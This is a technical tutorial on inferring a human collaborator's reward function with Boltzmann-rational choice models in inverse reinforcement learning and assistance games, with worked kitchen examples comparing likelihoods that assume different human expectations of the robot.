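# Inferring a Human Teammate's Reward Function from Actions with Boltzmann Rationality Models

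## The inference problem and the Boltzmann model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. A robot that works beside people needs some version of this, since people rarely state everything they want. The usual method assumes that the person chooses noisily, taking better actions more often than worse ones, and infers the reward function from those choices.

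Suppose a person and a robot are preparing a meal together, and only the person knows whether it is soup or salad. If the person picks up a pot, the robot should consider soup more likely, though people also pick up pots to reach the colander underneath. How much the robot should shift its belief depends on how much more useful the pot is for soup than for salad, and on how reliably this person chooses the better action.

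### One reward, two players

The *state*, s, is everything about the kitchen that matters at a given moment, such as where the pot is and what is already chopped. An *action*, a, is something a player can do in that state. The *reward function* R(s, a; θ) scores each state and action, and θ stands for whatever the robot does not know about the reward function. In the kitchen, θ has two possible values, soup and salad. In a larger task, it might be a list of weights on speed, mess and distance from the stove. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so at γ = 0.9 a meal ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent of the same meal now.

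Picking up a pot earns nothing by itself. Its worth lies in the soup that follows. The *action value* Q(s, a; θ) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and choosing well from then on. It obeys a recursion:

Q(s, a; θ) = R(s, a; θ) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over chance.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put both cooks into one formal object, the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, which later writers often call an assistance game. It is a tuple:

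M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of reaching state s′ when the human takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R in state s. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) may now depend on both players' actions. The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀, which both players know, but only the human sees the value of θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, receive the same reward and observe each other's action.

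Sharing a person's reward differs from copying it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes.

They also prove that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's *belief*, the probabilities it gives to the values of θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. The proof turns the two-player game into a planning problem for one coordinator, with one hidden state for each pair of a state and a value of θ. The proof assumes that the players could agree on their strategies beforehand. Nobody can program the person, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, so in practice the robot needs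 a model of how the person will choose.

### From an action to a belief

Write b(θ) for the belief before the person acts. After the robot sees a_H in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = P(a_H | s; θ) · b(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a_H | s; θ′) · b(θ′)

The term P(a_H | s; θ) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the person would do this if θ were the truth. Every assumption about human behaviour enters there. The Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics, sets it to

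P(a_H | s; θ) = exp(β Q(s, a_H; θ)) / Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

In this single-agent form, the Q-values are those of a person cooking alone. Variants for teams differ mainly in what they use in place of Q. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly the person favours higher-value actions.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. A pot, an onion and a lettuce are within reach. For soup, the pot and the onion are each worth 2 and the lettuce 0. For salad, the lettuce is worth 2, the onion 1 and the pot 0. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each dish.

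| Person picks up | Value if soup | Value if salad | Belief in soup at β = 0 | at β = 1 | at β = 3 | as β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.995 | 1 |
| onion | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1 |
| lettuce | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0 |

When β = 1 and the goal is soup, the exponentials for the three options are 7.39, 7.39 and 1, so the teammate chooses the pot with probability 7.39/15.78, or 0.47. If the goal is salad, that probability is 1/11.11, or 0.09. Starting from even odds, seeing the teammate choose the pot raises the belief in soup to 0.47/(0.47 + 0.09) = 0.84.

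The sum in the denominator is easy to neglect. Under soup, the probability splits between two good actions, so each is weaker evidence for soup than its value alone would suggest. Dropping the sum would put the belief in soup at 0.73 after seeing the onion, instead of the correct 0.66. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought this likelihood into IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they fold the sum into a single constant in the posterior. That is safe only if the sum is the same for every candidate reward, and in general it is not. Computing the sum also requires a list of what the person could have done. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend the same formula to corrections, comparisons and switching the robot off, and they warn that the robot may assume the wrong set of options when nobody states them.

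At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so observing actions never changes the belief. As β grows without limit, only the best actions keep any probability, and each observation becomes a hard constraint that the chosen action must be at least as good as every alternative. If the soup-maker then absent-mindedly lifts the lettuce, the probability of soup drops to zero and no later evidence can raise it. If the person does something that isn't best under any candidate, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A very high β also discards information about how much better the best action is than the others. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot lost the least reward when it expected a teacher of intermediate rationality.

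If the robot will learn nothing more after reaching a belief of 0.84, it should choose the plan that maximises the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by that belief. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this plan is the best one. If more evidence is still to come, an action can also be useful for what it reveals, so maximising this average is no longer enough.

### Why an exponential

Many rules give better actions higher probability. Ramachandran and Amir briefly justified the Boltzmann rule by saying that it met their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". Better arguments for it come from psychology, economics and information theory, and each relies on its own assumption about the person choosing.

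The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). If a person is seven times as likely to reach for the pot as for the lettuce, that stays true when someone puts a carrot on the counter. The Boltzmann formula follows if the odds also depend only on the difference in value, d, through some increasing function ψ(d). With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between a and b, and d₂ is the difference between b and c. The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, exp(βd). With only two options, this constraint doesn't arise, and many other functions would also work. Decision Science News describes Luce's axiom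 as a theory with testable consequences that was kept simple on purpose, leaving out the similarity between options, and Luce did not present it as the truth about people.

The Boltzmann model can also be derived by assuming noise in the person's judgment. The person always picks the option that seems best, but each option's apparent value is its true value plus a random error. The errors are assumed to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, which is a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The probability that no option seems better than u is then exp(−e^(−βu) · Z), where Z = Σ_a exp(β Q(a)). Multiplying this by β·exp(−β(u − Q(a_H))), which picks out a_H as the option that reaches u, and integrating over u gives the probability of choosing a_H, exp(β Q(a_H))/Z. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* starts from the same assumptions, and economists call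 the result the logit model. The errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, or 1.28 units of value when β = 1.

Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that with three or more options and independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces Luce's axiom. For choices between pairs, other distributions do too. Normal errors, the more familiar assumption, give somewhat different probabilities.

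Economists also interpret the noise differently from most roboticists. Train (2009), in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, splits an option's worth into a part the researcher can model and an unobserved part the researcher treats as random. On this interpretation, a surprising choice may reflect something the person cares about that the model omits, rather than a mistake. The likelihood is the same either way, but a robot that treats every surprising choice as an error will try to correct people who made no mistake.

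The third derivation treats careful choice as costly. Let π be the person's probabilities over actions, and let H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) be their entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a; θ) + (1/β) H(π)

is the Boltzmann formula. A low β makes precision expensive. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate β to the energy a person who starts out indifferent can spend on finding good actions. Jeon and colleagues reach the formula from a person who settles for good enough. Fix the amount ε by which the person's average reward falls short of the best available, assume nothing else, and the distribution of highest entropy is again Boltzmann, with exactly one β for each ε. In the kitchen, a soup-maker falls short by 0.67 on average at β = 0, by 0.13 at β = 1 and by 0.0025 at β = 3.

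Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula and the entropy term together from axioms. The argument separates chance from choice. Standard expected-utility theory governs the lotteries that the environment runs, while two further axioms, IIA and monotonicity, govern how an agent picks among its own actions. Monotonicity is mild: better actions get more probability, and improving an option never makes the menu worse. IIA does the work, and it comes in two parts. *Policy IIA* is Luce's condition with the odds tied to differences in value, and together with monotonicity it already forces the exponential. *Value IIA* requires that an action's probability depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. This forces the value of being in a state to be

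V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

Substituting this V into the usual recursion gives the *soft Bellman equation*. With the soup values and β = 1, the three-item menu is worth 2.76, although its best item is worth 2. Pitis interprets the excess over the average outcome as the value of being able to choose. Pitis also acknowledges that the theorem assumes choice has this value and that Value IIA is a strong assumption. The theorem requires at least three actions. The axioms don't determine β, and a change in β can be offset by rescaling the reward.

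For a robot that reads people, this result supports less than it may seem to. Pitis offers the axioms as constraints on how an artificial agent should choose, with no claim that humans obey them. Reasonable choosers can break IIA. One of Pitis's examples is an agent that is unsure what each option is worth, draws one guess for each and takes the highest. It prefers a to b at odds of 3 to 1, and the odds fall to 2 to 1 when a third option of known value joins the menu. Near-duplicate options cause trouble as well. (Cundy and Filan list IIA among the principles that the Boltzmann model violates. The model satisfies it; people are the ones in doubt.)

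The three derivations are therefore weaker support than their number suggests. Each derives the exponential from an assumption that researchers would have to test on real people: constant odds, Gumbel errors, or a penalty measured in Shannon entropy. People still use the formula mostly for practical reasons. It needs one parameter, it never gives an observed action zero probability at finite β, and it is a sensible default when we know only that the person tends to do better than chance.

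### How the model developed

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described every reward function that would make it so. This left too many candidates, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal and many less trivial rewards also fit. They chose among them with a heuristic, preferring the reward under which the observed behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin.

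Ramachandran and Amir represented the ambiguity with a probability distribution over all the candidate rewards, and used a Boltzmann likelihood to allow for the expert's mistakes. They showed that the earlier algorithm was a special case of this approach. When the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, the earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero. On randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with slightly suboptimal simulated experts, their method recovered rewards and behaviour more accurately than the older one. Because the experts were simulated, the test provides little evidence about whether people choose this way.

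*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so a path's probability grows with the exponential of its total reward. The paper illustrates the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One road out of A leads straight to B, and the other forks into two routes. If the driver chooses action by action, each road gets half the probability, so the direct route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. If the driver chooses among whole paths, each route gets a third. When the world has no randomness, choosing action by action with the soft Bellman equation gives the same probabilities as choosing among whole paths. The equation adds (1/β) log 2 to the value of the forking road for its two good continuations, so the driver takes that road two times in three and each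 route gets a third.

Ziebart and colleagues tested both versions on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the most probable route under the path version matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, against 77.3 per cent for the action version and 72.4 per cent for a model that took the fastest route. Modelling preferences improved the match much more than choosing the path version over the action version did. A later refinement, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles worlds in which actions have random results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

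### When the observer also acts

In all of this work up to 2008, the learner observes without taking part. In CIRL, the robot participates too, and several assumptions made for a passive observer no longer hold.

Ramachandran and Amir multiply the likelihoods of successive actions, which is valid because they assume that the expert follows a fixed policy regardless of what happened earlier. But a cook working with a helper adapts to what the helper does. If a robot has just fetched the wrong vegetable twice, the cook may start acting differently, even though the kitchen and the planned meal are the same.

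The action values change too. A person who wants soup may lay out bowls instead of filling the pot, because the robot is next to the stove and can fill it. Laying out bowls looks like a poor move towards soup if the person is modelled as a lone cook, but it may be the best action available once the values account for what the robot could do.

People also have a reason to choose actions that teach the robot what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a toy office-supplies task. A person makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behavior, and starts with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, infers that θ is below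 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would give up 0.02 in the first step and gain 4.1 in the second. People can therefore do better by breaking standard IRL's assumption that they ignore the robot, and a designer should expect experienced users to do so.

### The order of work

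Someone who builds such a robot goes through roughly these steps, often with some backtracking.

1. List the states, the actions of both players and the candidate values of θ, and put a prior on θ. A reward that is missing from the list can never gain belief.
2. Choose the likelihood. This means deciding how the robot's own actions enter it, and whether the person may be acting partly to inform the robot.
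3. Compute the action values under every candidate, or approximate them where the task is too large, and choose a way to represent the belief.
4. Set β, or estimate it along with θ, and start updating.
5. Work out which differences between rewards no amount of this data could settle. Where the robot has some say over what happens next, steer towards situations that would settle the rest.
6. Watch for choices that fit none of the candidates well, and let the belief move less when they appear.
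7. Test the inference with people, since a simulated Boltzmann chooser will always suit a Boltzmann model.

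## How the robot's best action enters the likelihood

Suppose the person has a bowl of tomatoes and can either chop or slice them. The robot can then purée what is in the bowl or toast some bread. Dinner is tomato soup or tomato toast, and only the person knows which. These invented numbers give the joint action value, Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which is the total future reward expected when the person takes a_H and the robot takes a_R:

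| Person | Robot | Value if soup | Value if tomato toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| chop | purée | 3 | 0 |
| chop | toast | 0 | 1 |
| slice | purée | 1 | 0 |
| slice | toast | 1 | 2 |

The Boltzmann model needs a single value for chopping, but in the table that value depends on what the robot does. For a person who wants soup, chopping is worth 3 if the robot purées and 0 if it toasts, while slicing is worth 1 either way. In the lecture slides *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan labels the single-agent formula "missing the future robot actions". A designer therefore has to assume something about what the person expects the robot to do. Four such assumptions are in use, and which one fits depends largely on the order in which the person and the robot act.

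### A person who ignores the robot

The simplest option is to leave the robot out and keep the single-agent Boltzmann likelihood. Its action value, Q_alone, is what an action is worth to someone who will do the whole job without help. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, take this approach for a robot arm that helps people eat and for a robot that shares a gift-wrapping task. They assume that users don't change their goals or actions in response to the help, and acknowledge that this leaves all the inference to the robot. They know of a model in which users adapt, but consider it computationally intractable for continuous states and actions. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a similar likelihood, which scores each of the person's movements by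 how close it brings them to a task and doesn't include the robot's position.

Planning is much easier if the robot assumes that the human cook considers only the recipe and the ingredients prepared so far. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the robot can then treat the cook as part of the environment. It faces a one-player planning problem in which only the recipe is hidden.

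A likelihood based on Q_alone works well enough when the person could do their part alone, as when they reach for one of several cups, but it fails when they couldn't. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a kitchen in which only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Both of its example recipes, soup and salad, need toasted bread, and the team earns a reward only for a finished meal. A person cooking alone would earn nothing whatever they did, so Q_alone is zero for every action under both recipes, and a robot using this likelihood would learn nothing from watching them.

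### A person who sees the robot's action first

If the robot has already begun to act when the person chooses, its action is a known quantity:

P(a_H | s, a_R; θ) = exp(β Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ)) / Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a, a_R; θ))

Fisac and colleagues adopt this order of play because people can usually predict a robot's next action once they see it start. In the tomato example, if the robot is already putting bread in the toaster, only the two toasting rows of the table apply. In those rows, slicing scores 1 more than chopping for both soup (1 against 0) and tomato toast (2 against 1). The probability of chopping is therefore 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 for either dish, so observing a chop leaves the belief in soup at 0.50.

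If the robot is visibly setting up the blender instead, chopping is worth 3 and slicing 1 for soup, and both are worth 0 for tomato toast. The probability of chopping is then 0.88 if the human wants soup and 0.50 if they want toast, so seeing them chop raises the belief in soup to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50) = 0.64.

The a_R in this formula has to be the action the person saw before choosing. If the robot reaches for the bread after the person chops, and then uses the toasting rows to interpret the chop, it is assuming the person already knew it would reach for the bread.

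*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) conditions on the robot's whole planned sequence of actions. Dragan acknowledges that this gives the person access to the robot's plan. That's a much stronger assumption than Fisac and colleagues make, since the first half-second of an arm movement may reveal the robot's next action but rarely the five after it.

### A person who moves first and expects the best reply

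Often the person acts and the robot responds. A natural assumption is then that the person values each action by the best thing the robot could do with it:

P(a_H | s; θ) = exp(β max_{a_R} Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ)) / Σ_a exp(β max_{a_R} Q(s, a, a_R; θ))

This is the *best-response likelihood*. Each alternative in the sum has its own maximum, because the robot's best reply to slicing may differ from its best reply to chopping.

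If the human wants soup, the robot's best reply to chopping is to purée, which makes chopping worth 3. Slicing is worth 1 whatever the robot does next. With β = 1, the exponentials are 20.09 and 2.72, so the probability of chopping is 20.09/22.80 = 0.88. If the human wants tomato toast, the robot's best reply to either action is to toast, which makes chopping worth 1 and slicing worth 2. The exponentials are then 2.72 and 7.39, so the probability of chopping is 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. If the robot initially considers both dishes equally likely, seeing the human chop raises its probability for soup from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77.

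Published versions don't always write out the maximum. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) studies a person and a robot who take turns in a grid with locked doors, fetching keys so that the person can reach one of four gems. It values an action by the cost of the lowest-cost joint plan that starts with it. The planner chooses the robot's next move in that plan to suit the gem in question, so the value already accounts for the robot's best reply.

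Ying and colleagues describe this as treating the team as a single mind that already shares the goal. They acknowledge that this is odd, because in their model the person also gives the robot instructions, which a single mind would not need. They defend the simplification as an approximation that takes little computation, since an observer doesn't have to track what each team member believes about the other. Their full model, including the instructions, had a correlation of 0.96 with the guesses of people watching the team. This supports it as an account of how onlookers interpret a team, but is weaker evidence about how a person inside the team chooses, because the researchers constructed the action sequences themselves, partly with a planner and partly by hand.

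### A person who expects a particular policy

The person may also have a definite idea of how the robot behaves, and it may not be flattering. Write π_R(a_R | s, a_H) for the probability that the person gives to each reply. The value of an action is then an average:

P(a_H | s; θ) ∝ exp(β Σ_{a_R} π_R(a_R | s, a_H) Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ))

If a person thinks the robot will choose randomly between puréeing and toasting, they value chopping at 1.5 and slicing at 1 when they want soup. When they want tomato toast, they value chopping at 0.5 and slicing at 1. The values differ by 0.5 in both cases, so the probability of chopping is 0.62 if they want soup and 0.38 if they want toast. After a chop, the inferred probability that they want soup is 0.62.

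This form suits a robot whose policy the person knows. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021), the robot commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the person observes it before responding. In one example, the robot unlocks doors in a maze while the person heads for a target that the robot doesn't know. The robot's policy determines the maze layout, and the person solves an ordinary one-player problem inside it. A person with the same target takes different paths in different layouts, so the robot has to interpret each path using the layout its policy created.

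Malik and colleagues consider a robot that reacts to the person's actions. The robot's plan specifies an action for now and a further plan for each action the person might take next. For instance, the robot might prepare meat now, then prepare more bread if the person prepares bread, or more tomatoes if the person prepares tomatoes. The person values each of their possible actions by the outcome the robot's plan would lead to after it.

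The robot usually doesn't know what the person expects it to do. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, infer this expectation together with the person's goal. They list several policies that the person might attribute to the robot, compute the likelihood of the person's actions for every pairing of policy and goal, and sum over the policies to get the belief about the goal. In the tomato example, suppose the person is equally likely to expect puréeing or toasting. The probability of chopping, averaged over the two expectations, is 0.57 if the goal is soup and 0.38 if it is tomato toast. One chop raises the belief in soup from 0.50 to 0.60 and the belief that the person expected puréeing from 0.50 to 0.72.

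That 0.60 differs slightly from the 0.62 for a random robot. With the random robot, the person is sure the robot acts randomly and averages the *values* before choosing. Here, the person expects a specific action but the robot doesn't know which one, so the robot averages the *likelihoods*. The difference is small in this example, but it grows when β is high.

| What the person expects | Value of chop, slice if soup | Value of chop, slice if tomato toast | P(chop) if soup | P(chop) if tomato toast | Belief in soup after a chop |
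|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toasting | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| puréeing | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| a random reply | 1.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| the best reply for the dish | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Every row has the same action, prior and β, but the chop should either leave the robot's belief unchanged or make it fairly confident of soup, depending on what the person expects.

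### What the maximum gets wrong

The best-response likelihood assumes that a person who chops tomatoes expects the robot to purée them if the person wants soup, and to make toast if the person wants tomato toast. A robot that does not know which dish the person wants cannot choose its reply this way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes this restriction explicit for a game in which the person moves first. The assistant's strategy maps the person's observed action to a reply, so in any one round it has only one reply to chopping. The maximum in the likelihood uses a different reply for each θ, so it assumes the robot already knows the θ it is trying to infer.

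Suppose the robot picks whichever reply has the higher average value under its belief. After slicing, toasting is at least as good as puréeing for both dishes, so the robot toasts. After chopping, the average value of puréeing is 3 times the probability of soup, and the average value of toasting is the probability of tomato toast. The robot therefore purées if the probability it assigns to soup is above one quarter.

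From even odds, the best-response likelihood raises the robot's belief in soup to 0.77 after a chop, so the robot purées. Someone who chopped but wanted tomato toast would therefore get a reward of 0, not the 1 given by the maximum. A person who foresees this chops for tomato toast with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 instead of 0.27. The chop is then stronger evidence of soup than the best-response likelihood implies, and the correct belief is 0.88.

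The error can also go the other way. Suppose the robot starts 95 per cent sure of tomato toast. After a chop, the best-response likelihood raises the belief in soup from 0.05 to 0.15, which isn't enough to make the robot purée, so it toasts whatever the person does. A person who wants soup and foresees this gets 0 from chopping and 1 from slicing. They are no more likely to chop than someone who wants tomato toast, so the belief should have stayed at 0.05.

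A maximum is never smaller than an average, so the best-response likelihood can overestimate an action's value but not underestimate it. But the robot's belief depends on the differences between action values, and the overestimates can widen or narrow those differences. A designer therefore can't correct for them just by making the robot slightly more or less cautious.

The maximum has a second weakness, which appears when the robot is good at making up for poor human actions. If the robot's best reply to each human action leads to an equally good outcome, all the maxima are equal and the likelihood of each action is 1 divided by the number of actions. When this holds for every candidate reward, the robot learns nothing from the person's choice, and more observations in the same state wouldn't help.

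A partial version of this is enough to cause trouble. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have a person and a robot finish a block structure by placing one block each, first the person and then the robot. A block can go on the side or on top. One target shape needs both blocks on the side, and the other needs one in each place. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1:

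| Person | Robot | Both on the side | One in each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

If the target has one block in each place, the robot can complete it after either human action, so both are worth 2. Even a perfectly rational person then plays "side" half the time. If the target has both on the side, "side" is worth 2 and "top" is worth 0, so a perfectly rational person always plays "side". Starting from a belief b in the both-on-the-side shape, seeing "side" gives

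b′ = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below one third, b′ stays below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person had played "top" instead, the robot would have put its block on the side and built the same wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this ceiling for a robot that assumes the person ignores it. In this game the best-response likelihood gives the same ceiling, because the same two actions are still tied when the robot replies perfectly. They avoid the ceiling by having the person average over what an uncertain robot would actually do. This breaks the tie and also accounts for people who choose an action partly for what the robot will learn from it.

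So the better the robot is at compensating, the less it can learn from people's actions when the likelihood uses the maximum over its own actions. Repairs usually take the robot time and effort, though, and a designer who includes these in Q recovers some of the information. If fixing a careless chop lowers Q by half a unit, then at β = 1 the person picks the better of the two actions 62 per cent of the time.

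The best-response likelihood is still a reasonable first choice for a robot that responds to people. For each candidate θ, the robot only has to solve one planning problem in which everyone knows θ. Averaging over the robot's real policy is circular, because the policy depends on how the robot updates its belief, the update depends on the likelihood, and the likelihood depends on the policy. Taking the maximum over the robot's actions also becomes accurate when the robot is about to find out what the person wants, for example because it always asks before doing anything irreversible.

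### The same assumption in later steps

The tomato dinner ends after one reply. In a longer task, Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ) also includes everything that happens afterwards, and most papers compute it by assuming that both players act optimally for θ from the next step on. So a robot can use the likelihood for a person who sees its current action, which has no explicit maximum over the robot's actions, and still assume that it will know the dish from the next step on.

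Lazarski and Fernández Fisac state this assumption explicitly. They average over the robot's immediate reply, then use an "oracle" value computed as if the robot knew the goal. They also identify a class of games in which this value is exact because a single well-chosen action reveals the goal. Fisac and colleagues avoid the assumption by making the robot's belief an input to Q, while Malik and colleagues do so by valuing the robot's actual plan, including its mistakes. Both alternatives require considerably more computation.

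### Leaders and followers

Two drivers approaching a roundabout don't share a reward, and neither has an assigned turn. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, allow for both orders of play. Let u_H and u_R be whole sequences of controls over the next two seconds, and let R_H and R_R be the total rewards that the human driver and the robot car collect over that time from a starting state x. A human *follower* takes the robot's sequence as given:

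P(u_H | x, u_R; β) = exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R)) / Z₁

A human *leader* expects the robot to adjust:

P(u_H | x; β) = exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R*(x, u_H))) / Z₂

Here u_R*(x, u_H) is the robot's action sequence that maximises the *robot's* reward R_R, given the human's sequence u_H, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums of the numerators over all the sequences available to the human. The follower form is the likelihood for a person who sees the robot's action first, applied to whole sequences. The leader form becomes the best-response likelihood if both players have the same reward.

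The objection to the maximum is weaker in the driving example than in the kitchen example. The robot car maximises its own reward, which it knows, so the leader form doesn't assume the car has knowledge it lacks. But the human driver has to know the robot car's reward.

Tian and colleagues learn the weights in the human's reward beforehand from recorded driving. During the encounter, the robot updates a joint belief over the driver's role and β. A kitchen robot could add θ to the same calculation, but it would then have to track more combinations of role, β and θ.

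They also tested what happens if the robot assumes that the driver ignores it. In simulated roundabout merges with a driver who did respond to the robot, the robot's safety controller overrode its plan at a rate of 24.7, against 4.7 with the leader and follower models. The robot treated ordinary accommodation, such as slowing down to let it in, as unexplained behaviour, and fell back on guarding against everything the car could physically do. There were no collisions in either case. The driver was a program that followed the interactive model, so the comparison shows the effect of ignoring interaction where it exists but doesn't establish how often human drivers interact in this way.

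### Physical corrections

A person can also act by pushing the robot. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the example of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee too high above a table. The person pushes it down. The motors and the push act on the same joints, so the arm moves according to the sum of the robot's action u_r and the human's action u_h:

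P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ)) dũ

The integral runs over every push the person could have made. The formula has no separate β, which is the same as setting it to 1. The reward also includes a penalty on the square of the push, because people would rather not intervene.

Here too, the person sees the robot's action before choosing their own. Losey and colleagues also state that the person expects the robot to have learned the true θ and behave optimally after the current step. Under this assumption, a push is meant to correct only the current step. Someone who doubts that the robot has understood may push harder or hold on longer, and a robot using this formula could wrongly infer a stronger preference about the mug's height.

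Computing Q for a moving arm takes too long to do during a push, so in practice they compare whole trajectories. The robot takes its planned path ξ_r, bends it smoothly in the direction of the push, and treats the result, ξ_h, as the path the person wanted:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

R(ξ_h; θ) is the task reward summed along the path, and λ sets how much the person dislikes departing from the robot's plan. The person is now choosing the robot's future path directly, so there is no later robot policy to guess. The robot must instead guess how a brief push translates into a whole path.

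The set of alternatives also matters. Dragan's slides give a version in which the person only decides whether to make this particular push or leave the robot alone:

P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) = exp(β Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ)) / [exp(β Q(x, u_R; θ)) + exp(β Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))]

Suppose that, under some θ, leaving the arm alone is worth 0, a small push is worth 1 and a large push is worth 3. If the only options are leaving the arm alone and the small push, the probability of the small push at β = 1 is 0.73. With all three options, it falls to 0.11, because a person with that reward would probably have pushed harder. In the two-option version, any improvement over leaving the arm alone counts as support for θ, while the full version also accounts for how hard the person pushed. The full version is better if people can push as hard as they like, but the two-option version is safer if the person is awkwardly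 placed or nervous of the arm.

### Telling the forms apart

The order in which the person and the robot act rules out some of these likelihoods before anyone collects data. A person can't respond to a robot action that hasn't started, and a robot that commits to an action before the person moves can't choose it as a best response to that move. The choice among the remaining likelihoods depends on what the person expects the robot to do, which probably varies between people. A newcomer may ignore the robot, while someone who has worked beside it for a month may predict its behavior better than its designer can.

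An experimenter who assigns the dish can test these expectations by changing one thing at a time and counting how often people chop. At β = 1, the tomato example gives these predictions:

- Let the robot pick up either the blender or the bread in plain view before the person chooses. If people respond to what they see, those assigned soup should chop 88 per cent of the time with the blender out and 27 per cent with the bread out. People who ignore the robot should show no difference.
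- Take the blender away, and tell people so. People who expect the best reply should go from 88 to 27 per cent when making soup, because the best reply to chopping is now worth nothing. People who plan as if alone should carry on as before.
- Tell half the people that the robot has the recipe and the other half that it doesn't. If people credit the robot with knowledge regardless, those making tomato toast should chop 27 per cent of the time in both groups. If they take its ignorance into account, and it starts from even odds, the rate should drop to 12 per cent in the second group.

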